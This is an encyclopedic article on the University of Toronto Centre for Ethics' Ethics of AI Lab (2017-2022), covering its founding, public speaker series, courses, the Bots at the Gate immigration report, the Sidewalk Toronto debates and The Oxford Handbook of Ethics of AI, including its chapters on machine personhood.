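# The Ethics of AI Lab at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics: aims, activities and output

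## How the Lab began, what it aimed at and who belonged to it

The Ethics of AI Lab was an interdisciplinary programme at the University of Toronto's Centre for Ethics. It was active from 2017 to 2022 and dealt with the ethical, legal and social questions raised by artificial intelligence. Its members gave public talks, taught courses, held fellowships and published, but the Lab did not build or test AI systems. Two of the works most closely tied to it are *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2020), a reference work of nearly 900 pages, and the Grey Hoodie Project, a critical study of technology companies' influence on academic research.

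The Centre for Ethics, founded in 2005, places itself between academic research and public discourse and opens most of its events to the public. Its subjects have ranged from assisted suicide and electoral reform to the songs of Leonard Cohen. The Centre's *Faculty Associates*, a list that goes back to the founding year, includes more than a hundred professors from philosophy, law, political science, religion, medicine, management and a dozen other fields. A programme that mixed disciplines was therefore ordinary for the Centre, although AI was a new subject.

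### From a choir performance to a speaker series

Markus Dubber, a law professor who writes mainly on crime and punishment, became the Centre's director in 2016. Sorensen (2017), writing for the university's news service, traces his interest in AI to a performance by his daughter's choir, where he ran into another parent, Ajay Agrawal of the Rotman School of Management. Agrawal had founded the Creative Destruction Lab, a programme that helps very young companies grow, many of which use AI. Dubber began going to its events to hear what ethical questions came up, and came away thinking that computer scientists wanted to talk about ethics but often lacked a framework for doing so. He lists himself in his CV as the Creative Destruction Lab's "Lab Ethicist" from 2017.

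Dubber opened the Centre's autumn speaker series that year with a talk by Joe Halpern, a computer scientist at Cornell University and a Toronto graduate, under the title "Ethics of AI in Context". The Centre's online journal, C4eJ, published the recording as *Moral Responsibility, Blameworthiness, and Intention* (Halpern, 2017), dated 15 September 2017. About 80 people came, more than double the usual number. Dubber turned the talk into a series, which had reached five talks by late October, and had to start a waiting list. These figures explain why he continued, though they come from the university's own news service and cover only one autumn.

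The timing helped the Lab. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning (the method behind most current AI), was an emeritus professor at the university and also worked at Google. Raquel Urtasun, a computer scientist there, was running Uber's self-driving car laboratory in the city. The Vector Institute, a centre for AI research, was nearby, and the Ontario government was trying to attract foreign AI companies. But Canada received only a small share of the world's investment in AI. University Affairs' *Ensuring a responsible and ethical development of artificial intelligence* cites an estimate of 0.7 percent between 2013 and 2018, which was still the fifth-largest share. The same article reports complaints, including one from the Toronto policy scholar Daniel Munro, that Canadian AI governance paid too little attention to ethics, a gap Dubber was also trying to address.

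### When the Lab was founded

On the Lab's page, the Centre for Ethics dates its work from 2017, the year of Halpern's talk, but nothing called a Lab seems to have existed a year later. Sorensen (2018), in an article that the Faculty of Law reposted on 25 October 2018, wrote that Dubber "envisions" an AI ethics lab, with more fellowships and courses, an annual conference, more international speakers, and placements for students in companies or research groups working on AI. By then the Centre had added three research fellowships and a graduate course to the talks.

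Dubber's CV says he was the Lab's founding director from 2018 to 2022. On its page for a workshop held in March 2019, the Centre for Ethics wrote that it had "launched" the Lab, starting with the talks and the graduate course. That page includes revisions made after the workshop, so it is weak evidence for the exact month of the launch. The Centre for Ethics' *Job* (2019), a postdoctoral job advertisement dated 22 July 2019, is firmer evidence that the Lab existed by then, because it refers applicants to the Lab as an existing body.

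The activity probably began in September 2017 and got its name in late 2018, when there were fellowships and a course for the name to cover. If so, "since 2017" is accurate for the talks but slightly too early for the Lab. Much of what Dubber envisioned later happened. The Centre lists at least one workshop or conference for each year from 2019 to 2022, but no placement scheme.

### Ethics "in context"

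The Centre gave the Lab a broad purpose. On the workshop page, it argued that the world had rushed to apply the science of AI and had left the ethics behind, and that closing the gap would take people from many disciplines. The Lab called this approach "Ethics of AI in Context". *Editors' Preface* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2019) gives the fullest explanation of it. The preface opens the Handbook, which Dubber edited with Frank Pasquale, a law scholar then at the University of Maryland, and Sunit Das, a Toronto neurosurgeon. It uses "contextual" in four senses, and the Centre copied all four onto the Lab's page.

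The first is that ethics belongs alongside other ways of judging conduct, such as law, regulation, philosophy and policy. Suppose a cancer-screening algorithm misses a tumour. A philosopher may ask who deserves blame, a court may ask who must pay, and a regulator may ask whether the hospital should have used the product. The hospital needs all of these answers, which can differ.

AI also has to be studied together with related technologies, and the editors name machine learning, Big Data and robotics. A self-driving car, for example, is a robot that relies on patterns learned from large collections of data, so a complaint about how it behaves on the road may turn out to be about how its maker collected the data.

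The editors' third sense, "interdisciplinary from the ground up", meant that the humanities, the social sciences and professions such as law and medicine take part along with computer science. In the same year, for example, Avery Slater, a professor of English, spoke on the ethics of the halting problem, a classic result about the limits of computation, and the computer scientist Richard Zemel spoke on fair automated decisions.

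Finally, the approach covers everyone involved in AI, from engineers and venture capitalists to officials, self-regulating professions and the general public. One of the Centre's "flash events", which it arranged at short notice on matters in the news, was about predictive policing, the use of software to forecast crime. Under this approach, that subject includes the company that sells the software, the police force that buys it and the residents of the streets where officers then patrol.

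This definition excludes very little. It specifies who should take part and what they may discuss, but includes no method for resolving a disagreement between a lawyer and an engineer. It does counter the common habit of treating the ethics of AI as a question about the machine alone. The standard example is whom a self-driving car should hit when it cannot avoid a collision. That question leaves out the manufacturer, traffic law and the design of the street, which the Lab wanted people to discuss.

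### Rules or professional judgement

Dubber favoured the model of professional ethics, in which the people who build and use AI exercise judgement in their everyday work, and this helps explain why the Lab took the form of a forum. He told Sorensen in 2017 that most rules for AI would be out of date long before they came into force and probably wouldn't be easy to apply to real problems. He admitted it was disquieting that "what's left is you and your attempt to do the right thing."

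He kept this view in later interviews. In Zulak (2020), *Centre for Ethics's Markus Dubber launches the 'Oxford Handbook'*, he said that each new technical development brings a new ethical issue, so the ethics keeps changing with the technology. He also denied that anyone needs a degree in ethics to have an ethical view. In the Centre for Ethics' *Urban experts tackle Toronto's most pressing ethical issues*, he seems less interested in professional ethicists than in getting people to think about the dilemmas in their own fields. If rules cannot keep up, the programmer or the doctor has to decide, and needs practice in moral reasoning to do so. One way to get that practice is to argue with people who see the problem differently. This view leads fairly naturally to a speaker series and a course rather than a draft statute.

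Professional judgement, however, works in medicine and law partly because binding rules back it. A doctor who abuses it can lose a licence or a lawsuit. Most people who write software hold no licence, and an employer can replace an engineer who delays a product for reasons of conscience. The people a system harms may also have no contact with its builders. C4eJ's *Conference* (2022), written by the organisers of a conference the Centre hosted in June 2022, argues that AI as used by companies and oppressive law enforcement often serves the powerful and excludes those affected from shaping it. It also notes the limits of ethical principles and guidelines. It does not demand legislation, but its description is hard to reconcile with relying on the builders' good judgement.

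Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, had raised a related objection in the Centre's own series in October 2018. In his abstract in the Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI in Context* (2018), he argues that "the ethical lens is too narrow", and that adding ethics courses for computing students misses the larger problem of how technology affects society and who is steering it.

Some rules also go out of date faster than others. A regulation that names a particular technique may well be obsolete within a few years, but a duty not to discriminate in hiring, or to compensate people injured by a defective product, applies whatever software a company uses. Dubber's objection is therefore strong against detailed technical rules and much weaker against broad duties. It still has some force against broad duties, because somebody has to work out what they require of a new system, and courts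 are slow. On balance, binding duties with room for judgement in applying them seem better than judgement alone, especially where the harm falls on outsiders.

The Lab never adopted Dubber's preference as a doctrine. The questions he and his co-editors set for the Handbook include how ethics can inform legal constraints on AI and what part professional self-regulation should play. Dubber also told Sorensen in 2018 that the Centre wanted to help researchers and others understand the questions, not to provide answers. This was a more modest ambition than he had voiced a year before, when he said the university "could become the conscience of AI". Given the aim he described in 2018, the Lab did not fail on its own terms by producing no technical standards or model laws.

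### The faculty affiliates

The Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI Lab Affiliates* lists 13 professors. The largest group, fewer than a third of the total, came from computer science and engineering.

| Field | Faculty affiliates | Themes the Centre gave them |
|---|---|---|
| Computer science, engineering and information | Mark Fox, Frank Rudzicz, Brian Cantwell Smith, Richard Zemel | Smart cities; healthcare; foundations; algorithms and bias |
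| Law | Abdi Aidid, Markus Dubber | Law and crime; for Dubber also humanities, professional judgement and foundations |
| Literature | Eva-Lynn Jagoe, Avery Slater | Humanities and education |
| Philosophy, and history and philosophy of science | Mark Kingwell, Karina Vold | Foundations |
| Medicine | Sunit Das | Healthcare |
| Political science | Ronald Deibert | Security and surveillance |
| Economics | Nicola Lacetera | Markets and commerce |

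Smith, a philosopher of computing, gave one of the first talks. According to the Centre for Ethics' *Ethics of AI* (2017), he argued that the systems people are likely to build can only "reckon", and that ethical deliberation takes full judgement, which goes well beyond reckoning. Fox, an engineer who works on cities, asked in his abstract in *Ethics of AI in Context* (2018) how anyone can hold a whole system to account when a decision emerges from many interacting AI programs. Das spoke on the hopes and nightmares of AI in medicine, wrote with students on the limits of certainty in diagnosis, and co-edited the Handbook.

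Affiliation seems to have involved little commitment. The affiliates kept their posts in their own departments, and the Centre mentions no duties or pay for them, whereas its 2019 advertisement for a postdoctoral researcher listed duties including research and helping to bring disciplines together. For most affiliates, the Centre records a talk or two and perhaps a Handbook chapter. Ten of the 13 have at least one item in the part of C4eJ set aside for the ethics of AI. The items under Jagoe's and Lacetera's names are about other subjects, such as the politics of reading and payment for kidney donors, and Vold has none. Deibert, Kingwell and Smith had been faculty associates of the Centre since 2006, and Das, Jagoe and Lacetera became associates in 2017, as the talks were starting. The Lab also had student affiliates and fellows, who produced some of its most original research.

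Very little is on record about the Lab's funding. The university's Office of the Vice-President, Research & Innovation co-sponsored the March 2019 workshop, but the Centre does not state the amount. Dubber's CV lists grants going back to 1995, but none for the Lab. He held a role at Agrawal's accelerator, but there is no sign that the accelerator paid the Lab.

### How it ended

The last dated event on the Lab's page is a conference, Trust and the Ethics of AI, which the Centre streamed online on 20 June 2022. The lists of fellows end with 2021–22. According to Dubber's CV, his terms as director of both the Centre and the Lab ended in 2022. The Centre for Ethics later moved the Lab to the "Past Projects" menu on its website.

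The philosopher Sergio Tenenbaum succeeded Dubber as director of the Centre, probably in mid-2022. A Centre for Ethics job advertisement with a deadline of 23 May 2022 names Dubber as director, and another with a deadline of 10 August 2022 names Tenenbaum. However, the University of Toronto's *New Roles for Faculty Members* (2023) gives 1 July 2023 as the date he took on the role. The advertisements are more likely to be right, because they were written at the time for applicants who needed to know whom they would work for. The 2023 notice may reflect a renewed or more formal appointment, though that is a guess.

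The Centre does not say when or why it closed the Lab. Dubber's departure may have contributed, since Sorensen had called the AI programming "very much Dubber's brainchild", but it cannot be the whole explanation. The Centre's Race, Ethics and Power Project, which Dubber also founded, continued under a new director, William Paris, whereas nobody appears to have taken over the Lab. C4eJ, another of Dubber's foundations, fell dormant but has since resumed under new editors. The Centre later returned to AI with a project on algorithmic bias in Canada, which it was hosting in 2025 and 2026.

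## The public talks and the courses built on them

The Lab did most of its public work through a speaker series, Ethics of AI in Context, which ran from September 2017 to June 2022. The talks were free and usually took place on Tuesdays, about every two weeks during the teaching year. The Centre for Ethics lists 76 events over the five academic years, with nearly the same number each year.

| Year | Events listed | Examples |
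|---|---|---|
| 2017–18 | 15 | Brian Cantwell Smith on reckoning and judgement; Frank Rudzicz on automated healthcare |
| 2018–19 | 16 | Regina Rini on deepfakes; Virginia Eubanks on software that profiles the poor |
| 2019–20 | 15 | Ifeoma Ajunwa on automation as a remedy for bias; Anna Goldenberg on AI in healthcare |
| 2020–21 | 16 | Alex Hanna on data and transparency; Rodrigo Ochigame on racial capitalism |
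| 2021–22 | 14 | Kelly Hannah-Moffat on ethics washing; Wendy Wong on data rights |

The counts are approximate. One of the 2021–22 entries is a conference on AI in medicine that the Centre postponed, and a few others belong to neighbouring series, such as a set of computer science lectures. A workshop with nine speakers counts as one event. The list also omits at least one talk that the Centre advertised under the series' name, by the criminologist Mariana Valverde in February 2018.

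The speakers came from a wide range of disciplines, even by the Centre's standards. *Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Context*, the Centre's description of the graduate course that grew out of the talks, lists 18 fields that past speakers had represented, including architecture, music and religion.

### How the topics changed

In the first autumn, many speakers asked what machines are and whether they can think or judge. Joe Halpern looked for formal definitions of blame and intention, the computer scientist Hector Levesque spoke on the role of thinking in intelligent behaviour, and Mark Kingwell asked about respect for an "artificial other". Medicine was the other early theme. By the spring of 2018, more talks were about decisions software makes about people, including one by the legal scholar Vincent Chiao on algorithms in criminal sentencing.

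None of the 15 titles from 2017–18 mention race or policing, but five of the 16 from 2020–21 do. For example, Kate Robertson, Cynthia Khoo and Yolanda Song presented a human rights analysis of police algorithms in Canada, and Devin Guillory spoke on anti-Blackness among AI researchers. Part of this change came from the Centre as a whole. I. Bennett Capers's talk on policing in the year 2044 belonged to a separate series on critical race studies, and by August 2020 the Centre's journal, C4eJ, had a section on the ethics of Black Lives Matter. Talks on medicine continued, though. Juliette Ferry-Danini spoke on opaque medical AI in January 2021, and Sunit Das returned that November.

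Later speakers also examined the field of AI ethics itself critically. In October 2020, Mohamed Abdalla spoke on technology companies' influence over universities. In February 2021, Elettra Bietti spoke on "ethics washing" and "ethics bashing". Ethics washing means using talk about ethics to avoid regulation, as when a company publishes principles and then cites them as a reason why it needs no new law. Ethics bashing means dismissing moral philosophy because companies misuse it. Hannah-Moffat, a Toronto criminologist, took up the subject of ethics washing a year later. Between those two talks, the series covered government algorithms and the Toronto police board's policy on AI.

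A company could, in principle, point to a university talk on ethics as a sign of its good intentions. Inviting people who study that tactic was a healthy development for a lab that itself offered discussion instead of rules. It doesn't prevent companies from using the series this way, but it makes the series less useful for that purpose.

### Bots at the Gate

The flash events let the Centre respond within days. On 28 September 2018, Petra Molnar, a researcher at the law faculty's International Human Rights Program, spoke about a report, published two days earlier, on automated decisions in Canadian immigration. She had written it with Lex Gill, and the programme produced it jointly with the Citizen Lab, a Toronto group that studies digital technology and human rights.

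*Bots at the Gate* (Gill and Molnar, 2018) traced the government's experiments with automation back to at least 2014. The government wanted to automate some of the work of immigration officers and to help them assess some applications from immigrants and visitors. Recent announcements suggested that much wider use was coming. The decisions at issue range from simple ones, such as whether an application is complete, to ones that take a good deal of judgement, such as whether a marriage is "genuine" or a person is a "risk".

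The paper found that using software to support or replace human judgement in this area threatened to violate Canadian and international human rights law. A particular concern was the effect of errors on people without citizenship, who often have weaker legal protection and less access to legal expertise. A wrong decision is therefore harder for them to contest and may end in deportation.

They relied on public statements, policies and drafts from the immigration department and the Treasury Board, which sets rules for federal administration, and on a comparison with Australia and the United Kingdom. They had filed 27 access-to-information requests that February and were still waiting for answers. The report is therefore better evidence of what the law requires of such systems than of how often they went wrong.

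Gill and Molnar made seven recommendations. They asked the federal government to publish a full, regularly updated account of every automated system used in immigration, to adopt a binding standard for such systems across government, and not to buy or develop new ones until existing systems met that standard. They also called for an independent body to oversee all the systems, a public method for deciding which administrative processes are suitable for experiments, source code that is open by default (with limited exceptions for privacy and national security), and a task force that included academics and civil society.

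This differs greatly from Markus Dubber's preference for professional judgement, but most of it consists of broad duties, such as disclosure and outside review, and his objection to rules is weak against those. The freeze is more debatable. It protects applicants from untested software, but it would also stop a tool that only checks whether a form is complete, and human officers can be slow and biased too. A freeze limited to judgements about people, such as whether a marriage is "genuine", would probably have met most of the concern with fewer drawbacks.

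The talk was a small part of a larger effort. Lowenstein and McKenzie, two law students who joined the launch in Ottawa, describe three days of meetings with departments, agencies and members of parliament. The Canadian government's website also hosts *A Human Rights Analysis of Automated Decision Making*, Molnar's slides on the report. Officials evidently heard the argument, but that does not mean they adopted it.

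Two weeks after Molnar's talk, the Centre held a flash event at which E.G. Rajan, president of the Indian technology company Pentagram Group, presented a system for predicting crime, and Hannah-Moffat responded. By contrast, no one from the immigration department is listed for Molnar's event. The format of Rajan's event seems better for a dispute about a live government programme because the audience can hear the people responsible answer questions, though it is harder to arrange in two days.

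### Sidewalk Toronto, before and after

The series gave more sustained attention to a plan for a "smart city" district on Toronto's waterfront, where sensors and data would help run buildings, streets and services. Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, was developing the plan with Waterfront Toronto, the public agency in charge of the land.

On 24 January 2018 the Centre for Ethics (2018) opened a related series, Ethics in the City, with a panel on the project. The panellists were Mark Fox, the engineer and Lab affiliate; Ruben Gaetani, a management professor; John Lorinc, an editor at the urban affairs magazine *Spacing*; Valverde; and Kristina Verner, a vice-president of Waterfront Toronto.

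They disagreed about whether the experiment was worth trying and on what terms. According to the Centre for Ethics, Gaetani warned that technology ventures can increase income inequality in a city but thought the risk worth taking. Fox said that anyone who expects to control and manage a system as complex as a city is "drinking more than Kool-Aid, more on the vodka side". Valverde pressed the two partners to release their framework agreement so that residents could see what they were proposing, and Verner replied that it would soon be public.

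The partners could fix Valverde's complaint by publishing a document, but Fox's would stand even if they published everything. Verner's promise was the most concrete result of the evening, although she may have been announcing a decision already made.

The Centre followed the panel with four more talks on smart cities in seven weeks. In the Centre for Ethics' *Canadian Smart Cities* (2018), the planning scholar Pamela Robinson said the technology clearly has value for companies and asked what it offers the public. Mireille Hildebrandt, a scholar of law and technology in Brussels, spoke after visiting the site, which was still bare. Valverde's lecture, the Centre for Ethics' *The End of Public Works?* (2018), described the project as part of a longer shift from public works to partnerships with private firms. The open-government advocate Bianca Wylie gave the fourth talk, on the political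 economy of smart cities. Valverde also told O'Carroll, in *A Discussion on Tech in Toronto*, that many governments already had, or would soon have, legally binding data policies, which implies that a city doesn't need to let a developer propose the rules. She cited Barcelona's policy as more democratic than most.

Brasuell (2020) reports in *Sidewalk Labs Cancels Smart City Plans for Quayside on Toronto Waterfront* that Sidewalk Labs released its master plan in June 2019, met controversy and scaled the project back that October, before eventually cancelling it. Waterfront Toronto had voted to limit the project to 12 acres instead of 190, according to TTJ, a timber trade magazine. The smaller version would have had 12 timber towers with 2,500 homes, 1,000 of them at below-market rents.

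Sidewalk Labs withdrew on 7 May 2020. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Alphabet's Sidewalk Labs drops Toronto smart city project* (2020), its chief executive, Dan Doctoroff, blamed "unprecedented economic uncertainty" during the pandemic, which he said had made the 12-acre project too hard to finance without giving up core parts of the plan. Others thought the problems began much earlier, including Hackett (2020) in *Sidewalk Labs’ Toronto project was dead on arrival*. Critics writing in The Conversation blamed a deal between a land agency with no experience of data or intellectual property and a company with no record in urban development.

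These explanations are compatible. The pandemic cannot explain a cut made in October 2019, but a project with so much less land and so many opponents was probably less able to survive a property slump.

On 26 May 2020 the Centre held a second panel, this time online. The Centre for Ethics' *Sidewalk Toronto Revisited* (2020) invited Fox, Gaetani, Lorinc and Valverde to consider what had changed since 2018 and what anyone had learned, about the local project and about smart cities in general. Hildebrandt joined them. COHUBICOL's *Hildebrandt to speak at Sidewalk Toronto Revisited* (2020) gives the title of her talk as "Machines in the Loop: Smart for Whom?" (The Centre's list of talks puts the panel on 15 May, but the event notice and a report by MacLeod (2020), written on 28 May about that week's events, support the later date.)

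Verner did not speak in 2020, and neither panel included anyone from Sidewalk Labs. The second discussion therefore had no representative of either partner, when an account of their mistakes would have been most useful.

Discussion of Sidewalk continued after the project ended. *Book Forum on Smart Cities in Canada* (2021) comes from a January 2021 session on a collection that Valverde edited with Alexandra Flynn. The book covers Sidewalk alongside many other schemes, in places as different as Iqaluit and Montreal. In a spring 2022 talk, which the Centre for Ethics released as a podcast, Nathan Olmstead of the university's urban studies programme examined Sidewalk's term "urban data". He argued that rules built around individual rights don't account for how unequally people live in a city.

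### The courses

The graduate course, ETH1000, began in early October 2018 and took its teaching material largely from the public series. The half-credit course met about every two weeks throughout the academic year and was open to any graduate student at the university. The visiting speakers were meant to show how their own disciplines analyse an ethical problem.

The course and the public talks overlapped closely. The Centre's course description, apparently for 2021–22, names ten of the previous year's speakers, including Hanna, then at Google, and Ben Green of Harvard, and all ten appear in the public series for 2020–21. The class met on Tuesdays from 3 to 6 pm, and the Centre scheduled public talks at 4 pm on two Tuesdays in February 2022. On those days the students probably had an hour to themselves before the public arrived, and perhaps some time afterwards.

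This design let one invitation serve both audiences and gave students direct contact with people doing current work. However, the order of the material had to follow the speakers' calendars, whereas a conventional course can start with the basic concepts and build on them. That seems acceptable for graduate students who already had a discipline of their own, but a beginner would have needed more help from the instructor.

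The Centre for Ethics' *Our Approach* also lists two undergraduate courses: The Future of Work in the Age of AI, and Bias in Medicine: From Evidence Based Medicine to Artificial Intelligence. The Centre held a conference on the subject of the first course in May 2020. ETH1000 did not last long after the Lab ended. The Centre's *Courses @ C4E* lists it among the courses not taught in 2023–24.

Younger researchers had their own series, Ethics of AI in Context: Emerging Scholars. Its speakers included Toronto students such as Anne-Marie Fowler, who was writing a doctorate in the study of religion. *DSR Graduate Student Anne-Marie Fowler Speaks* (Bergot, 2020) announced her November 2020 talk on "the digital mind". Speakers from outside the university included Sabelo Mhlambi, a Harvard researcher who had built software for more than ten years. In his abstract for the Centre for Ethics, he argued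 that AI inherits a western picture of the person as rational and autonomous. He drew on African philosophy for an alternative in which someone becomes a person through relations with others. He argued that a system that reasons without knowledge of others tends to discriminate.

### What remains of the talks

The Centre recorded most of the series. Its list has video links for 14 of the 15 events in 2017–18, and it put later talks on its YouTube channel. It also released a selection as a podcast. The podcast has 61 episodes, the last published on 8 July 2022, and was still available on podcast services in 2026.

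The editors of C4eJ logged each recording as a numbered entry that other writers could cite. The five Sidewalk talks of January 2018, for instance, are entries 20 to 24 for that year. This was a sensible way to credit speakers who had given a talk but not written a paper, but it depended on the journal's website surviving.

That website is now a poor place to look for them. In C4eJ's *On reviving a journal* (2026), the new editors promised to restore what they could of several hundred older pieces. Some entries have text, including the one for the forum on Valverde's book. But the entry for Molnar's talk, *Bots at the Gate* (2018), has only a title and a citation, and the entry for *Toward a Handbook of Ethics of AI* (2019) has only a notice that the text is in preparation. According to C4eJ's *About the journal*, the editors keep older work as catalogue entries with links to the Internet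 Archive and do not republish full texts without permission.

The revived journal's new material also warrants caution. C4eJ's *Legal notice* (2026) gives a publisher in Halton Hills, outside Toronto, and mentions no university. An essay from July 2026, *The Ethics of a Provincial Gambling Monopoly Going Digital* (2026), directs readers to a listing of online gambling sites. Its citation line names Martin O'Neill as the author, but the essay discusses O'Neill's work in the third person, so the byline is doubtful. The Centre's YouTube channel, the podcast and archived copies of the old site are better places to start looking for the Lab's talks.

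### The same design in a later project

The Centre has since combined a public seminar with a credit course again, in Algorithmic Bias in Canada (ABC), which it hosted in 2025–26. ABC studies how AI systems come to treat groups of people unfairly. Its stated aims are to improve understanding of this bias and shape more equitable systems through academic work, public engagement and partnerships with industry, government and Indigenous communities.

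Karina Vold, a philosopher and former Lab affiliate who was on the Lab's speaker list in October 2020, founded ABC. In *When the algorithm is wrong*, from the Schwartz Reisman Institute (the university's institute for technology and society), she said that few people working on biased AI had any background in critical race studies or the philosophy of race. Her co-directors are William Paris and Sergio Tenenbaum, both philosophers at Toronto. Miron Clay-Gilmore, a postdoctoral researcher who studies predictive policing and counterinsurgency, also helps lead the project. The sponsors include the Centre, the Schwartz Reisman Institute, the telecommunications company TELUS and Chiefs of Ontario, an organisation of First Nations leaders. ABC's subject is much narrower than the Lab's, and the institute does not describe it as a continuation of the Lab.

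The timetable is very similar, however. The seminar meets every second Wednesday from 3 to 5 pm, and the Centre for Ethics lists six sessions in that slot, two weeks apart, from 14 January to 25 March 2026. The Centre's *C4E Algorithm Bias Project Internships* (2025) describes a year-long half-credit course built around the seminar. The class runs from 2 to 5 pm, which gives students an hour before the speaker begins. The course is for fourth-year undergraduates, each of whom also receives a $5,000 internship with TELUS or Chiefs of Ontario. Dubber had hoped in 2018 to place students in outside organisations, and ABC does so on a small scale.

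Some speakers and questions have also recurred. Ishtiaque Ahmed, who spoke in the Lab's series in January 2021, returned in November 2025 to discuss how communities in the Global South repair, label and live with AI systems. In January 2026 another speaker examined what happens when officials apply statistics to individuals. A figure such as "30 percent of this group default on loans" describes a population, but people easily take it as a fact about an individual applicant's character. The speaker argued that using accurate statistics can wrong people in this way, so better data alone would not remove the problem.

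In February 2026 Gideon Christian, a law professor at the University of Calgary, spoke on facial recognition and racism. His cases included Canadian court disputes over the removal of refugee status, a more specific version of the danger Molnar had described at the Centre in 2018. Christian could draw on litigation, whereas Gill and Molnar had worked mainly from policies and drafts.

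## The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI and its student bibliography

The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI, the Lab's largest publication, began only months after the Lab's first talk. Dubber and colleagues date the idea to late 2017, when the working title was "Handbook of Ethics of AI in Context". They had dropped "in Context" by the summer of 2018, when they wrote to possible authors.

On 1 and 2 March 2019, nine speakers presented work in progress at a workshop in Toronto. The Centre for Ethics lists, among others, Judith Donath of Harvard on artificial entities, the economist Anton Korinek on the rise of AI and the law professor Ellen Goodman on smart cities. Avery Slater was the only speaker from the University of Toronto. All except Jason Jackson of MIT, who spoke on political economy, have chapters in the finished book. Those eight speakers' chapters make up less than a fifth of the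 book's total.

Oxford University Press published *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* (Dubber, Pasquale and Das, 2020) on 9 July 2020 and a paperback in 2021. The book has 44 chapters and 881 numbered pages. The editors had finished their preface in August 2019 and expected the book to come out the following spring.

### What the Lab contributed

Two of the three editors of *The Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI*, Markus Dubber and Sunit Das, belonged to the Lab. The third, Frank Pasquale, came from outside, as did nearly all of the 59 people who wrote chapters. Only two chapter authors, Slater and Mark Kingwell, were among the Lab's 13 faculty affiliates. Counting the whole book as the Lab's research would be misleading, because the Lab's contribution was mainly editorial. Its members helped choose the subjects and authors, and its students compiled the bibliography.

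Dubber's experience probably helped a new programme publish a large reference work with a major press. The biographical notes for the *Oxford Handbook of Ethics of AI* describe him as co-editor of several other Oxford handbooks and editor-in-chief of the law section of the publisher's online series. Pasquale was already known in the field for *The Black Box Society* (2015), a book on secret algorithms in finance and internet search.

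The book also drew on the public talks. Petra Molnar, who had presented *Bots at the Gate* at the Centre in 2018, wrote the chapter on migration.

### The five parts

The editors asked for freestanding essays that focused more on raising new questions than on reviewing the existing literature. They also defined AI loosely, so the book could cover both everyday machine learning software and machines that might one day be conscious.

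| Part | Chapters | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| I. Introduction and Overview | 3 | Explains what AI is and how its ethics relates to neighbouring fields, such as data ethics and robot ethics |
| II. Frameworks and Modes | 4 | Compares ethics with law, policy, regulation and professional self-regulation |
| III. Concepts and Issues | 14 | Covers problems that arise across many technologies, such as bias, privacy and the future of work |
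| IV. Perspectives and Approaches | 13 | Shows how particular disciplines, countries and regions discuss the subject |
| V. Cases and Applications | 10 | Examines AI in areas such as health care, transport and the military |

Joanna Bryson opens Part I with an overview for lawyers and regulators. She discusses AI as an artefact that people design, then covers good practice in software engineering.

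In Part II, Tom Slee of the software company SAP writes about the "incompatible incentives" of private firms and considers ethics boards, algorithms that outsiders can audit, and "guardrails". Two other chapters in this part bear directly on Dubber's preference for professional judgement. Urs Gasser and Carolyn Schmitt examine what professional norms can do, while Karen Yeung, Andrew Howes and Ganna Pogrebna, in a chapter subtitled "An End to Ethics Washing", propose design, deliberation and oversight centred on human rights. The editors evidently didn't use the book to promote Dubber's view alone.

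Timnit Gebru's chapter on race and gender is a good example of Part III because it examines one problem in several technologies. Gebru covers a hiring model at Amazon, facial analysis software, and machine translation from Arabic.

In Part IV, Danit Gal compares South Korea, China and Japan, looking at popular culture as well as government policy. The chapter covers both China's national AI plan and the Japanese cartoon robots Astro Boy and Doraemon. Goodman's chapter on smart cities, in Part V, discusses privatisation, "platformization" and domination as challenges to democratic government. Under privatisation, Goodman mentions Alphabet, the parent company of Google and of Sidewalk Labs, which was involved in the Toronto dispute.

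### Kingwell on sentient machines

Kingwell asks whether a sentient AI, one that can have experiences such as pain, would be a person. Kingwell (2017) had raised a similar question in *Respect and the Artificial Other* in the Lab's first month, asking what part personhood, respect, tolerance and sympathy should play in people's relations with future AI, and whether other ideas from political theory apply.

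The chapter keeps this political approach. Kingwell discusses crimes against humanity, opposition to universalism and the philosopher Giorgio Agamben before turning to the androids of *Blade Runner* and *Battlestar Galactica*. This order presents the status of machines as a new case of an old political problem, in which those already recognised as persons decide who else counts as one.

*Designing AI with Rights, Consciousness, Self-Respect, and Freedom*, by Schwitzgebel and Garza, in another 2020 collection from Oxford, argues that some possible AIs would deserve the same moral consideration as humans. It starts from the premise that if one being deserves a certain degree of moral consideration and another does not, there must be a relevant difference between them. It then claims that some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any relevant way. Someone who rejects the conclusion has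 to name a relevant difference, and being made in a factory doesn't seem to be one.

However, this argument is about AIs that resemble humans in every relevant respect, and sentience is only one such respect. Students from the Lab summarise several opposing views in C4eJournal's *Part III. Concepts & Issues*. Sherry Colb and Michael Dorf, for instance, hold that sentience entitles a being to moral concern whether or not it is a person. Few people would call a mouse a person, but it can suffer, which is a reason not to hurt it. The same might be true of an AI that could feel pain and do little else.

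Another, more practical objection is that nobody may be able to tell whether an AI is sentient. Schwitzgebel (2023) argues in *The Full Rights Dilemma for A.I. Systems of Debatable Personhood* that treating such systems as persons and refusing to do so could then both be disastrous. People may sacrifice real human interests for things that have no interests worth the sacrifice, or they may commit grave wrongs against real persons.

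David Gunkel, who wrote the Handbook's chapter on philosophy, offers one possible reply in a 2019 paper that the students also summarise. He argues that the moral status of AI should depend more on social relationships than on inner properties such as consciousness. Kingwell's interest in respect and tolerance fits this view, since people extend both to strangers without first proving that the strangers have inner lives.

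This reply works for protections that demand little of people, such as a rule against tormenting lifelike robots for fun. It is much weaker where interests conflict. A firefighter who can save either a child or a robot needs to know whether the robot can be harmed, and its owner's fondness for it does not answer that question. Relying on relationships could also lead people to favour a charming machine that feels nothing over an ugly one that suffers. Schwitzgebel's objection limits how much anyone could safely do with the claim that a sentient AI would be a person, though it does not refute the claim.

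Kingwell returned to the subject in the book *Singular Creatures*, considering whether humans can live alongside their creations or must struggle with them for superiority. *It Thinks, Therefore . . . ?*, Sallas's (2023) review of the book, begins with a *Star Trek* episode in which a scientist wants to dismantle the android Data, who insists on a right to self-determination.

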